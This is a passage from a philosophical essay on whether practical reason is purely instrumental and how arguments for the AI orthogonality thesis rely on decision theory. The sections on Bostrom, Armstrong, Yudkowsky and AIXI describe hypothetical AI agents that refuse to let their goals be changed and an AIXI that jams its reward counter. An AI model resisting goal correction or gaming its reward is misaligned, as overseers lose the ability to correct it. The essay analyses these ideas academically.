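In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick called instrumental rationality the default theory because everyone who discusses rationality can take it for granted. Hubin agrees that the burden of proof is probably on the anti-Humean. Most anti-Humeans accept the usual Humean reasons and add others, and they have mostly argued as if they had to justify the additions.

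Nearly everyone accepts that people should take suitable means to their ends, but the claim that reason requires nothing more is less widely accepted. Nozick distinguished the two claims. He asked whether instrumental rationality was the whole of rationality and argued that it wasn't.

In theoretical reasoning, all parties accept deductive logic, but few philosophers treat it as the default standard and conclude that someone whose consistent beliefs defy the evidence is reasonable until proved otherwise. A Humean can answer that people agree about evidence but disagree about ends. People do disagree about usury, but they disagree much less about whether mud is worth wanting for its own sake.

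If the burden-of-proof argument succeeds, we should not believe in requirements of reason beyond consistency until somebody has defended them. This is a reason for caution, but it is much weaker than the thesis that no end is irrational in itself.

According to Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, philosophers once commonly held that practical rationality is wholly instrumental, but those who now write about rational requirements more often list several kinds. One widely accepted requirement is that a person should intend to do what she believes she ought to do. The exhaustiveness premise allows for this, since it is a consistency requirement. But suppose the client who wants to spend her retirement sailing becomes convinced that she ought to spend it with her grandchildren. If she still intends to sail, her intention is inconsistent with her belief, but consistency doesn't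 settle whether the belief is well founded. A defender of the premise has to say either that no such belief can be well or badly founded, or that her belief is really about what she wants.

### Where reasons stop

The client says she is saving to buy a boat. She wants the boat so she can sail, and she wants to sail because she loves it. Hume gave a similar chain, from exercise to health to the avoidance of pain, and observed that it cannot go on for ever. Elijah Millgram attacks instrumentalism in his doctoral dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), but he also explains why people find it natural. It is hard to see what could support a conclusion about what to do except some goal or desire that the person already has. If all practical reasoning starts from desires, people can reason about how to get what they want but not about what to want in the first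 place.

The chain of reasons does have to stop, but it doesn't follow that every stopping place is equally good. I may believe that the train has left because the platform is empty, and that the platform is empty because I can see it. I have no further reason to offer, but I could still be looking at the wrong platform. Similarly, among reasons for acting, "because it would hurt" seems a good place to stop, while "because I want a saucer of mud" makes most people want to ask why.

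The argument also leaves open what the chain of reasons ends in. A Humean thinks the client's reasons end in the fact that she loves sailing. A critic of the Humean may think they end in what is good about sailing, which the client has noticed and the adviser hasn't.

### Criticism that nobody can shrug off

Williams's argument that reasons must be able to move people seems to tie reasons more closely to desires. Korsgaard (1986) argues in *Skepticism about practical reason* that his argument cannot stand alone, because doubts about whether reason can move us always presuppose doubts about whether reason has anything to recommend.

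Hubin concedes that the simple version of the argument fails, because every theory can include the claim that rational people are moved by their reasons, and none can plausibly include a stronger one. His own version relies on the nearly universally accepted view that reasons pass from ends to means. If we tell a selfish man that he has reason to count everyone's happiness equally, he can answer that he doesn't care about everyone's happiness. A Humean criticism starts from what he does care about, so he can't give that answer. Hubin admits that someone may value a thing and remain unmoved by it, but he considers this an anomaly, because part of what it means to value something is to be typically moved by it.

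Hubin suspects that many anti-Humeans want a stronger criticism of the immoralist. Calling him immoral had no effect, so they want to call him irrational. But if rationality required him to care about other people, he could dismiss rationality as easily as he dismissed morality.

Humean criticism has a real advantage, as Hubin points out, because the person criticised already cares about the standard. But the exhaustiveness premise holds only if criticism without this advantage is not criticism by reason. Someone might believe, against all the evidence, that Napoleon was a woman, and care nothing for evidence or history. He can dismiss anything a historian tells him, but his belief is still unreasonable. Hubin himself says only that his point favours Humeanism, and that it does not answer every objection.

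Hubin also describes a kind of thinking that fits neither side well. A person who wonders whether to take morality seriously may be trying out an outlook, and partly creating her values as she does so, rather than looking for means to her ends or finding out what she already values. Hubin calls this a precondition for practical reasoning rather than an instance of it. But people seem to do it more or less thoughtfully, and anyone who thinks so has some reason to doubt that consistency and the choice of means are the only things to assess.

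The premise creates a problem for moral philosophers who hope to justify morality to any rational chooser, whatever her ends. Piper argues that if a set of moral rules serves everyone's ends, it presumably serves wicked ends too, so serving everyone's ends can't be what morally justifies the rules. If the justification assumes a benevolent chooser, it works only for benevolent people. This doesn't show that the premise is false. Some philosophers would accept these consequences, since something good can also serve wicked ends, as a good road system is useful to burglars.

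### Dreier on the norm nobody can do without

James Dreier offers a principled reason to accept the instrumental norm and no others in *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997). He borrows from a story by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts A and accepts that if A is true then B is true, but won't conclude B. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, that if both of those are true then B is true. The tortoise accepts this too, but still won't conclude B. Adding premises never helps, because the tortoise lacks the willingness to infer.

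Suppose the client wants to retire at fifty-five, believes that she has to save, and has no inclination to save. Giving her another desire, to take the means to her ends, wouldn't help. Saving would then serve two of her desires, but her trouble is that she doesn't take the means to what she desires. Following the instrumental norm is part of being able to act on reasons at all, not just one more thing that she wants. By contrast, someone who doesn't accept that she should keep her promises can still act on plenty of other reasons.

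Finlay (2009), in *Against all reason?*, attributes an objection to Humeans to Thomas Nagel, Jean Hampton and Korsgaard. They observe that the instrumental norm applies to me whatever I desire, so its authority cannot come from any particular desire of mine. A Humean who accepts it has therefore accepted one norm that doesn't depend on desires, and needs a principle for rejecting the rest. Dreier's answer would be to accept only the norms that nobody can do without.

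However, if a norm is indispensable, that is a good reason to include it but a poor reason to exclude others. The rule the tortoise lacks is just as indispensable to thinking, and nobody infers that it is the only rule for thinking well. Excluding every norm that isn't indispensable would also exclude too much, including transitivity. The woman who prefers sailing to golf, golf to gardening and gardening to sailing acts on reasons every time she swaps one membership for another, so she can evidently manage without transitivity. A Humean who relies on this argument therefore has to give up transitivity as well as morality as requirements of reason, and would be defending a narrower premise than step 3, which also allows consistency requirements.

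Finlay responds to the charge more sceptically in *Against All Reason?*. He argues that a satisfactory instrumental norm must be one that people can violate and that we can reasonably expect them to follow, and that no interpretation meets both conditions. If he is right, Humeans never accepted a norm independent of desire, because there isn't one. But then they can hardly cite everyone's acceptance of that norm as a reason to treat their view as the default.

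### Korsgaard on ends without reasons

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) argues that the exhaustiveness premise is incoherent. She holds that there can be no requirement to take the means to our ends unless some norms direct us to adopt certain ends.

Part of her case is that Humeans leave no room for irrational action, because Hume treats whatever a man pursues as his end. Hubin accepts this as an objection to defining preferences by choices. In one example, Arnold visits a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room, and he pays for the jacuzzi, the sauna, the pool and then the jacuzzi again. He behaves like the victim of a money pump, although he has simply had a pleasant evening.

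The obvious remedy is to distinguish what a person wants from what he does. Korsgaard replies that we must then say he *ought* to do what he really wants, which is more than an instrumental norm. Hubin finds this reply puzzling, because Humeans have always said that people ought to do what they really want. If Amelia goads her mother while wanting peace with her, a Humean can say that she ought to stop.

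Hubin thinks the serious difficulty is where reasons come from. He puts it as three claims that a Humean might make.

1. Practical reason endorses only what serves an agent's ends.
2. An end cannot pass on a reason unless there is a reason for the end.
3. Ends are beyond rational assessment in themselves.

Together these imply that practical reason endorses nothing. Warren Quinn questioned whether a desire could supply the missing reason by imagining a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on every radio he sees. It is hard to believe that this state gives him any reason to turn them on. Hubin answers that a mere disposition is not a desire or a value, since people are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings without valuing it. He grants that if the man also felt regret whenever he passed a silent radio, Quinn would probably still ask whether he had a reason to turn it on.

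Hubin's solution is to reject the second claim, and he draws an analogy with the philosophy of law. A parking regulation is valid because a council passed it under a statute, and the statute is valid because a legislature passed it under some more basic rule. The jurist Hans Kelsen thought that the most basic rule must be valid too, but could say only that we presuppose its validity. H. L. A. Hart replied that the question of its validity doesn't arise, because being valid just means meeting the tests that the basic rule lays down. Officials accept the basic rule itself. Similarly, Hubin says, an ultimate end is neither advisable nor inadvisable. It is a brute fact about a person, and an action is rationally advisable if it stands in the right relation to that fact.

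This seems to rebut the charge of incoherence, but Hubin accepts that calling an action advisable in his sense is not recommending it. He would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in this sense. He also says that judging actions from the agent's own standpoint is only one of the things we do when we talk about reasons. He has therefore shown that one kind of rational assessment can be made without judging ends, and reserving the words "rational advisability" for that kind is largely a choice of terms. Similarly, a law can be valid by Hart's test and still be unjust, and Hart didn't think the basic rules of a legal system were beyond criticism.

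If Korsgaard's argument succeeded, the exhaustiveness premise would be false, but we would not yet know which ends reason favours. Someone would still have to show that reason rules out a preference for mud.

Her argument could also lead to nihilism, the view that there are no reasons for action of any kind. As Millgram describes it in *Practical Nihilism*, any reason for accepting the instrumental norm rather than no norms is equally a reason for accepting norms about ends, and a nihilist can bring against the instrumental norm any objection that an instrumentalist brings against norms about ends. So one can't stop at instrumentalism, but one could reject all norms instead of accepting norms about ends. Korsgaard accepts norms about ends because she thinks nihilism is not an option in practice. Millgram, who says he once drew Korsgaard's conclusion too quickly, now thinks nihilism is an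 option.

Part of Millgram's case is that people are much worse at finding effective means than they suppose. For centuries doctors confidently gave treatments that did not work. More recently, when two careful trials found that injecting cement into fractured bones was no better than a placebo, spine surgeons testified at a professional conference that it had helped patient after patient. This suggests that people can live without much instrumental reasoning, but it is weak evidence that the instrumental norm has no authority. People are bad at probability too, and that doesn't show that its rules lack authority. But Millgram doesn't have to prove nihilism to weaken Korsgaard's argument. As long as nihilism remains possible, she has shown only that instrumentalism is unstable, and someone who finds norms about ends incredible may prefer to reject the instrumental norm as well.

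### Raz on the myth of instrumental rationality

A man who intends to poison his neighbour, and knows that he must buy poison to do it, is inconsistent if he doesn't intend to buy any. Broome's account of this inconsistency, which R. Jay Wallace also adopts, requires no norm about ends. On this account, the combination of attitudes is irrational, but the man can resolve it either by buying the poison or by giving up the murder, so it doesn't follow that he ought to buy the poison.

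In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) objects that buying the poison would still be one way of complying, so the man would have some reason to do it. Raz thinks nobody can create a reason for a murder by deciding to commit it. He concludes that philosophers have conflated two things, neither of which is specific to means and ends.

We have reason to make valuable things possible, whatever our ends are. If Annabel cares only about her career, and feeding her two-year-old child means nothing to her, Raz still finds it hard to deny that she has reason to feed the child, and therefore to buy food. People can also be at fault in how they deliberate. If a woman has decided to buy a car and knows that she must make an offer, but says she never intends to make one, her deliberation is at fault whether or not the car is worth buying. But the same faults affect the choice of ends. A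 chronic ditherer may miss the chance to carry out a plan, and may also fail to adopt an end that he can see he should adopt.

If Raz is right, reason cannot consist of instrumental standards and a few rules of consistency, because no separate set of instrumental standards exists. But he says that he assumes, rather than argues, that some reasons are not instrumental. A Humean will deny that Annabel has a reason of the relevant kind unless something she cares about depends on the child. Raz's picture of practical reason is attractive to people who already share his assumption, but it gives others little reason to accept it.

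Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, questions the inference that instrumental rationality is a myth because its faults also occur in choosing ends. If dithering is a fault in choosing ends as well as means, we could widen the category of instrumental failure to include every failure to follow one's own advice. Like Savage, he draws a comparison with logic. Experts agree more about whether an argument is valid than about whether its premises are true, and people likewise agree more about what someone should do given her ends than about which ends are worth having. He adds a case that Raz may find hard to explain, in which you think it would be crazy to go to a party, decide to go anyway, and forget to bring beer. Forgetting the beer is a practical mistake, even though you never thought that going was worthwhile.

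Sobel's reply preserves the category, but it does not support the claim that reason requires nothing else. Validity, similarly, is only one of the virtues an argument can have. Sobel favours the view that all of a person's reasons depend on her contingent concerns, but he defends that view elsewhere.

Raz also denies that holding contradictory beliefs is wrong as such, since you can discover a contradiction without learning which belief to drop. Sylvan reports that Raz's objections turned out to be special cases of a broader doubt about whether we have any reason to be coherent. That doubt threatens Humeans, who think reason requires only coherence, more than their critics. If coherence doesn't matter in itself, Humeans are left with almost no requirements of reason.

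### What the utility theorem can settle

*The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason* (Hampton 1994) begins with a disagreement among people who think that expected-utility theory describes reason. The philosopher David Gauthier thinks it puts into practice the idea that reason's only role is instrumental. Savage regarded it as a formal theory that is not about means and ends at all. Hampton objects to Gauthier's reading on the grounds that the theory relies on norms that are not instrumental. The instruction to take suitable means to one's ends doesn't obviously include transitivity or independence. Thoma and Ahmed support her, because each describes people who break an axiom while still serving their own ends.

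Hampton's point doesn't refute the exhaustiveness premise, which allows for consistency requirements alongside instrumental ones, but it does make the premise less attractive. A Humean could say that reason only serves desire if every norm were instrumental, but if some norms of consistency bind people whatever they want, the Humean has to explain why reason can require transitivity but not some concern for a sick child. In *The Authority of Reason*, Hampton goes further and denies that we can understand even instrumental reasons without appealing to an objective authority. A Humean can reply that this authority is no more mysterious than that of logic. That reasonably answers the charge of believing in something strange, but it doesn't explain why the requirements of reason should end with consistency, since people who accept logic generally accept standards of evidence as well.

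Gauthier and Savage could disagree in this way while accepting the same theorem. A Humean who cites the theorem in defence of agent 2 has to add that reason requires only consistency. A critic who cites Broome's use of the same mathematics to measure goodness has to add that some outcomes are better than others whatever anyone prefers. Each side rejects the other's philosophical claim, and a better proof of the theorem would not make either claim more likely to be true.

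## How arguments for the orthogonality thesis use decision theory

An agent can satisfy every axiom of utility theory and still prefer a saucer of mud to a child's recovery. According to the orthogonality thesis, even an extremely intelligent agent could want mud above everything else, so becoming more intelligent would not necessarily change the agent's preference.

The orthogonality thesis gets its name from a graph in Bostrom (2012), *The Superintelligent Will*, that puts intelligence and final goals on perpendicular axes, so that each point stands for a possible agent. Bostrom claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". For example, an artificial mind might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi for ever.

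The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) says that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as a goal that takes twenty years to consult. He also ignores low levels of intelligence, since one can always make an agent stupider. This leaves the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal.

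### Four versions of the thesis

In its most modest version, the thesis is only that such agents are possible. Bostrom explains in a footnote that he means logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human's) a particular goal might be very hard in practice. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, likewise claims only that at least one possible design has the goal, so a critic can't refute him by describing a design that couldn't have it. Even this version leaves the agent's environment unspecified. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a weak thesis, that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, from a strong thesis, that it is possible in every environment. If powerful neighbours could read machines' goals and destroyed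 any machine that wanted paperclips, that would count against only the strong thesis.

Yudkowsky also defends the claim that the agent is "as tractable as the goal". Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we would remember to eat and do useful research along the way. He claims that an agent who wanted paperclips for their own sake could make them at least as well. This would be false if such an agent needed a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and the blind spot made it less capable than someone who did it for the money. The claim is about how hard the agent's own thinking has to be, so engineers might still find the agent very difficult to build.

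Some also argue that intelligent agents would keep their goals. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he expects that taking it would lead to murders, which he doesn't want. For the same reason, an agent that maximises paperclips would refuse to become benevolent. If it expects to make a million paperclips by keeping its goal but only a thousand if it starts to care about human welfare, keeping the goal ranks higher under its present utility function. Bostrom treats this claim as part of a separate thesis, that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. He also lists exceptions, such as an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or one that already wants to become more compassionate.

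This claim comes closest to step 5 of the inference, that greater intelligence gives an agent no reason to change its ends. But the story about Gandhi supports a narrower claim, that an agent's present ends usually give it no reason to change them. Someone who thinks murder is wrong regardless of what anyone wants will say that Gandhi has a second reason to refuse the pill, and that a murderer has a reason to take the antidote.

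Finally, people sometimes use the orthogonality thesis to mean that the systems we build are likely to have strange goals. This doesn't follow from the other claims, and people who accept the thesis disagree about which goals are likely. Bostrom thought in 2012 that it was "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one with humane values. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), says instead that current training methods tend to produce complex, weird and unintended preferences, and that the thesis doesn't bear on how easy any goal is to instil. Armstrong expects designers to aim at a small range of goals, and thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to them that intelligence alone won't make a machine's goals good.

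### Swapping the utility function

The simplest argument that such agents are possible uses the decision theorist's picture of choice. An agent works out the expected utility of each action a that it could take, where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given that action:

EU(a) = P(o₁ | a)U(o₁) + P(o₂ | a)U(o₂) + … + P(oₙ | a)U(oₙ).

A program that maximizes expected utility needs a list of actions, a way to predict what each would lead to, and a table of utilities. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. These instructions are the same whatever numbers are in the table.

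Suppose a machine can give a sick child a drug, dig for mud or do nothing. The drug works with probability 0.8, digging produces a saucer of mud with probability 0.9, and if either fails, nothing changes. We can run the program first with agent 1's utilities (1 for a cure, 0.4 for no change and 0 for mud) and then with agent 2's (0 for a cure, 0.6 for no change and 1 for mud).

| Action | Cure | No change | Mud | Total with agent 1's utilities | Total with agent 2's utilities |
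|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Dig | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With agent 1's utilities the machine gives the drug, and with agent 2's it digs. Nothing else about the machine has changed.

Now suppose the machine becomes more intelligent and finds in the medical literature that the drug works 95 per cent of the time. The drug's total rises to 0.97 with agent 1's utilities and falls to 0.03 with agent 2's. A better search for options might also turn up a specialist to telephone or a digger to hire. Better predictions and a wider search help the machine reach outcomes with higher utilities, but they don't change the table. So the program can reach the same level of skill with either table, as long as the machine can store the table and recognise the outcomes listed in it.

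The argument works for programs of this kind because the programmer has kept the utilities separate from the predictions. It doesn't depend on the utility theorem or on any view about whether reason requires the axioms.

Armstrong says that this picture of a rational agent "encapsulates the Orthogonality thesis". He writes that if engineers built an AI on this model, the thesis would be "trivially true", since they could replace the utility function with any other. He adds that this holds only if the utility function is prescriptive, meaning that someone programs it in, rather than descriptive, meaning that it formalises preferences the agent already has.

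The utility theorem supplies only a descriptive utility function. If a woman's preferences among sailing, golf and gardening satisfy the axioms, an economist can write down a utility function for her, but a surgeon couldn't find the number for gardening in her brain and raise it. To give her a different utility function, we would have to change whatever makes her prefer sailing, and that might also change how well she thinks. Someone who argues that every rational agent has a utility function, and that we can therefore swap it, has switched from a descriptive utility function to a prescriptive one.

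Armstrong doesn't make this mistake. In an earlier draft, posted online as *General purpose intelligence*, he described the utility function as "packaged neatly and separately from the intelligence module". In both versions he adds that many designs have no such package, such as neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans. He then looks for arguments that would also cover those.

### AIXI

Armstrong also argues from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI repeatedly takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI isn't told which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. If the shortest program that describes an environment is K bits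 long, its starting weight is 1/2ᴷ, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. AIXI revises these weights as observations come in, and always takes the action with the highest expected total of future rewards. The calculation is uncomputable, so no computer could run AIXI even with unlimited time and memory.

Armstrong argues that we can pair any measurable goal with a reward. He calls AIXI the "theoretically best agent there is" among agents that maximise a reward signal, and it works with whatever signal we give it. To get an AIXI that makes paperclips, we would connect its reward to a device that counts them.

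Since AIXI can't exist, Armstrong then imagines asking an agent like it to design a smaller one that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. If the designer could succeed, the smaller agent is possible, even though the designer isn't. But the designer could succeed only if a capable agent with that goal is possible in our world, which is the question at issue. The thought experiment is better at showing what a critic has to believe. For some goal, the critic must hold that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong wish to build an efficient machine with that goal would be bound to fail. Armstrong reasonably finds this hard to accept.

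AIXI is the best agent only on average. Genewein and colleagues explain that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments with these weights, although others may do better in particular environments. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a perverse choice of language can make AIXI almost certain that it will never get any reward again if it departs from some fixed routine. It then follows the routine as long as the reward is tolerable, and so never discovers its mistake. When its intelligence is measured with a different language, AIXI can get close to the lowest possible score. This is only a small problem for Armstrong's argument, because he needs a very capable agent for each goal, not the best one.

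The reward is a bigger problem. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the standard AIXI represents only agents that maximise a reward supplied from outside. Connecting the reward to a different device changes AIXI's behaviour, but in one sense every AIXI has the same final goal, a high reward. An AIXI rewarded according to a paperclip counter would have no reason to make more paperclips if it could jam the counter at its highest reading. Yudkowsky similarly says that AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI that a computer could in principle run, can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, and that it would be hard to make it want large diamonds to exist.

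Wyeth and Hutter replace the total reward with any continuous utility function, which roughly means one that events in the very distant future affect very little. They prove that an optimal way of acting exists for each such function. The theory then allows much more of the free choice of goals that Armstrong's argument needs, though it still assigns utilities to sequences of the agent's own actions and observations.

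### Minds without a table of utilities

Armstrong considers minds in which nobody can find a utility function to replace. For these, he starts from the goals that people already have. He argues that if engineers can build a machine with human abilities at all, they can probably give it any goal that some human has had, and humans have included religious saints, serial killers and instinctive accountants. People also put great ingenuity into goals they adopt only for pay, such as assembling cars or writing press releases they don't agree with. So engineers could build a machine in which one part rewards another for its work, and the whole machine would pursue whatever the first part rewards.

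His best argument concerns an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. A much less intelligent machine that wanted paperclips could ask the oracle about each of its plans and carry out the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together they would form a superintelligent agent that wants paperclips, so anyone who denies that such an agent is possible has to deny that oracles are possible. The argument isn't quite complete, because the less intelligent machine will think of poor plans, and the oracle would have to suggest better ones. But many people who doubt that a brilliant mind could care only about paperclips would readily accept that a brilliant forecaster is possible.

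The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also makes its argument without a table of utilities. Its example is someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family, and who won't stop on realising that cubes are boring. The supplement argues that for every mind that can work out how to make lots of cubes for pay, there is another possible mind in which the same calculations directly control what it does.

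This assumes that the calculations would still work without the rest of the first mind. A good engineer may depend on curiosity, or on a dislike of ugly solutions, and might design worse cubes without them. Yudkowsky answers that a sufficiently intelligent agent would do research because it would see that research leads to more of what it wants. That is plausible for an agent that can already tell which research is worth doing, but it is harder to say whether an agent could learn to tell without ever having been curious.

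Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that intelligence and values are independent in real minds. He writes that their separation is "assumed a priori in classical decision theory" and that, although "convenient for mathematical modeling", it is highly unrealistic. He argues that any agent in the real world has far too many possibilities to consider. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns, has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves. Animals manage because their values direct their attention to food and danger. He thinks large language models do so by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible, and that they absorb human values along with this knowledge. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them, and that the chance of one proposing to make paperclips out of people is zero.

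Heylighen is right that a convenient assumption in a model is no evidence about how minds work. Reading the formula for expected utility as a description of how every intelligent machine works is much the same mistake as reading it as a complete account of reason. But his objection concerns particular kinds of mind, so it leaves open whether others are possible. Whatever directs an agent's attention also need not include concern for people. A chess program, for example, ignores most moves because they rarely help it to win. Heylighen also accepts that developers must train language models to refuse requests such as how to make a bomb. If so, the values that a model absorbs from human writing don't reliably control how it uses its knowledge.

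The simplest mathematical descriptions of agents with arbitrary goals don't include agents that can examine and rewrite themselves, so they don't rule out that self-examination might lead every agent towards the same few goals. Yudkowsky reports that researchers have since described agents that rewrite themselves and keep their goals, and that "all the specifications have a free choice of utility function". This is evidence for the orthogonality thesis, since the researchers might have found that only some goals survived. But the agents they had described by 2017 needed impractical amounts of computing time. Yudkowsky also reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a significant probability to the view that only some goals would be stable in powerful practical systems. Yudkowsky wants the thesis to be "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition", so the swap that Armstrong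 calls trivial isn't enough to establish it.

### What Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky say about reason

An argument that a machine could want mud above everything doesn't imply that wanting this would be reasonable. Bostrom separates the two questions. He says his thesis is about intelligence, which he defines as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and not about rationality, because some philosophers use "rationality" for something more demanding.

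Bostrom uses Parfit's example of a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference, who doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. Bostrom writes that he need "take no stand" on whether the man is irrational, provided we grant that the man is not necessarily unintelligent. The man could be excellent at planning. For example, he might book an agonising operation for a Tuesday and correctly work out which hospital has the shortest queue.

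Bostrom doesn't assess whether the man's indifference to Tuesdays is rational, because he thinks means-end skill matters most for predicting what a system would do. His neutrality is methodological, since he wouldn't have to change his argument if someone proved the indifference irrational. Defining intelligence as skill at choosing means also doesn't make his thesis trivially true, because every agent with enough of that skill could still end up with the same goals.

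Bostrom mentions Hume, but he discusses the Humean theory of motivation, according to which beliefs alone never move anyone. If that is true, an intelligent machine could learn every moral truth and remain unmoved. He says that the theory would support his thesis, but that the thesis doesn't presuppose it. Even if some beliefs can move an agent on their own, the agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. An agent might also be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs, or its mind might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

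Bostrom's thesis doesn't need the Humean theory of motivation, though some people in online forums think he is splitting hairs and should simply rest it on Hume. They argue that if desires can always outweigh the beliefs that move us, the Humean theory is close enough to the truth. But that theory is about every agent, while Bostrom needs only one possible agent whose desires are strong enough to outweigh such beliefs. A person who keeps a promise just because she believes she ought to would refute the Humean theory without affecting his thesis. People who do rest the thesis on the theory have so far made only a claim about psychology, which doesn't imply that no end is irrational.

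Armstrong calls the thesis analogous to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but says it is narrower and uses less value-laden concepts. He declines to discuss whether there are objective moral truths, partly because philosophers disagree about it and partly because he is asking what goals we could put into a machine. He does observe that "all human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds plausible, while the same claim about superefficient algorithms and a single task sounds ridiculous. He then repeats a joke from an online commentator, who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Armstrong uses the joke only against people who expect skill to turn into kindness, and it is a fair reply to them. It would be a poor reply to someone who thinks that a fully rational being would feed the hungry, since that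 person can agree that chess computers won't and add that they aren't fully rational.

Yudkowsky is the most explicit of the three, calling orthogonality "a descriptive statement about reality, not a normative assertion" and denying that it implies moral relativism. On his account, a paperclip maximiser works out only which actions lead to more paperclips. It never considers the value of human life, so it doesn't disagree with us about it. We therefore can't use its behaviour as evidence about what is justified. He uses only a weak version of Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought", on which we can find out whether it is sunny without first settling what anyone ought to do.

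He knows that some philosophers prefer "thick" definitions of intelligence or rationality, which require an agent's ends to be reasonable. He sets these aside for practical purposes, because a machine that can enclose a star to capture its energy is just as powerful if we call it unintelligent. This is a sensible way to choose a definition for predicting and controlling machines, but it doesn't show that the philosophers are wrong about reason.

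He does accept a conflict with one view in moral philosophy, that anyone who understands what is right must be moved by it, whatever kind of mind they have. That view is false if a paperclip maximiser could understand what is right and remain unmoved. But the view is about what motivates agents, so a philosopher who gives it up can still say that the maximiser has every reason to stop.

### Where the thesis about reason slips in

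Other explanations of the thesis are less careful. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, a survey of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) first state Bostrom's thesis correctly, as the claim that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. They then write that, relatedly, Hume argued that "a passion can never rationally be derived". They begin the next sentence with "In other words" and write that an AGI will use its intelligence to achieve its goals "rather than conclude that its goals are pointless".

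The words "in other words" imply that a claim about what reason can establish is the same as a prediction about machines. Either could be true without the other. Even if reason can show that some goals are pointless, a machine might never ask whether its own goals are. And even if Hume is right, a badly designed machine might wrongly conclude that its goals are pointless and stop. The word "will" also goes beyond Bostrom's thesis, which is only that such a machine could exist.

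This is a short passage in a survey, and the authors probably meant Hume as a helpful parallel. Their practical advice is that designers shouldn't expect good goals to appear as a system gets smarter. Elsewhere they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and that definition supports the advice about as well as Hume does. The survey would be no weaker without the sentence about him. But a reader who took that sentence at face value would think that AI safety research relies on a controversial claim about reason, or even supports that claim.

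The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a borderline case. In one dialogue, imaginary birds feel that a nest is correct only if it contains a prime number of stones. The supplement says that the birds aren't "confused or factually incorrect" to value this, and that if we call an AI's goal arbitrary, "the AI can call us 'arbitrary' right back". The AI can indeed do this, but a flat-earther can also call geographers deluded, and that doesn't make the two views equally well supported. To show that neither side's goals are better supported, Yudkowsky and Soares would need an argument about reasons, which the example of the titanium cubes doesn't provide. They may not want to show this, however. One of the birds insists that "thirteen is correct" is a true answer to a question that birds are born to ask, and a footnote allows that it can make sense to tell another human, "I think you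 are valuing the wrong things".

The slide from a modelling choice to a claim about reason is clearest in a popular argument that a final goal cannot be stupid. According to this argument, a belief is stupid if it ignores the evidence, and an action is stupid if it doesn't serve the agent's goals. An intermediate goal can also be stupid, as when someone buys a yacht to save money. But a final goal serves no further goal, so there is no standard to judge it by. On this view, a machine whose only final goal is to collect stamps may act stupidly by human standards, but its goal is no more stupid than ours.

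If "stupid" just means bad at predicting and planning, the claim that a final goal can't be stupid is true but nearly trivial, since a final goal is neither a prediction nor a plan. People who give the argument often use "intelligence" as a technical term for effectiveness, and they are usually answering someone who thinks a stamp-collecting machine would be too stupid to be dangerous. The argument succeeds against that objection. But the claim that there is nothing to judge a final goal against is much stronger. It relies on the exhaustiveness premise, that an agent's other goals are the only standard for judging a goal, and the machine's ability to outwit us does not support that premise.

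The same argument sometimes comes with the claim that strange final goals seem stupid to us because they would be useless as means to human ends. That may explain why collecting stamps at any cost seems stupid, but it doesn't fit Parfit's example very well. He calls the man's indifference to Tuesdays irrational, but not because it is a poor way to get something else, and he could say the same of a brilliant machine with exactly that indifference.

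## Whether the orthogonality thesis needs ends to be beyond rational assessment

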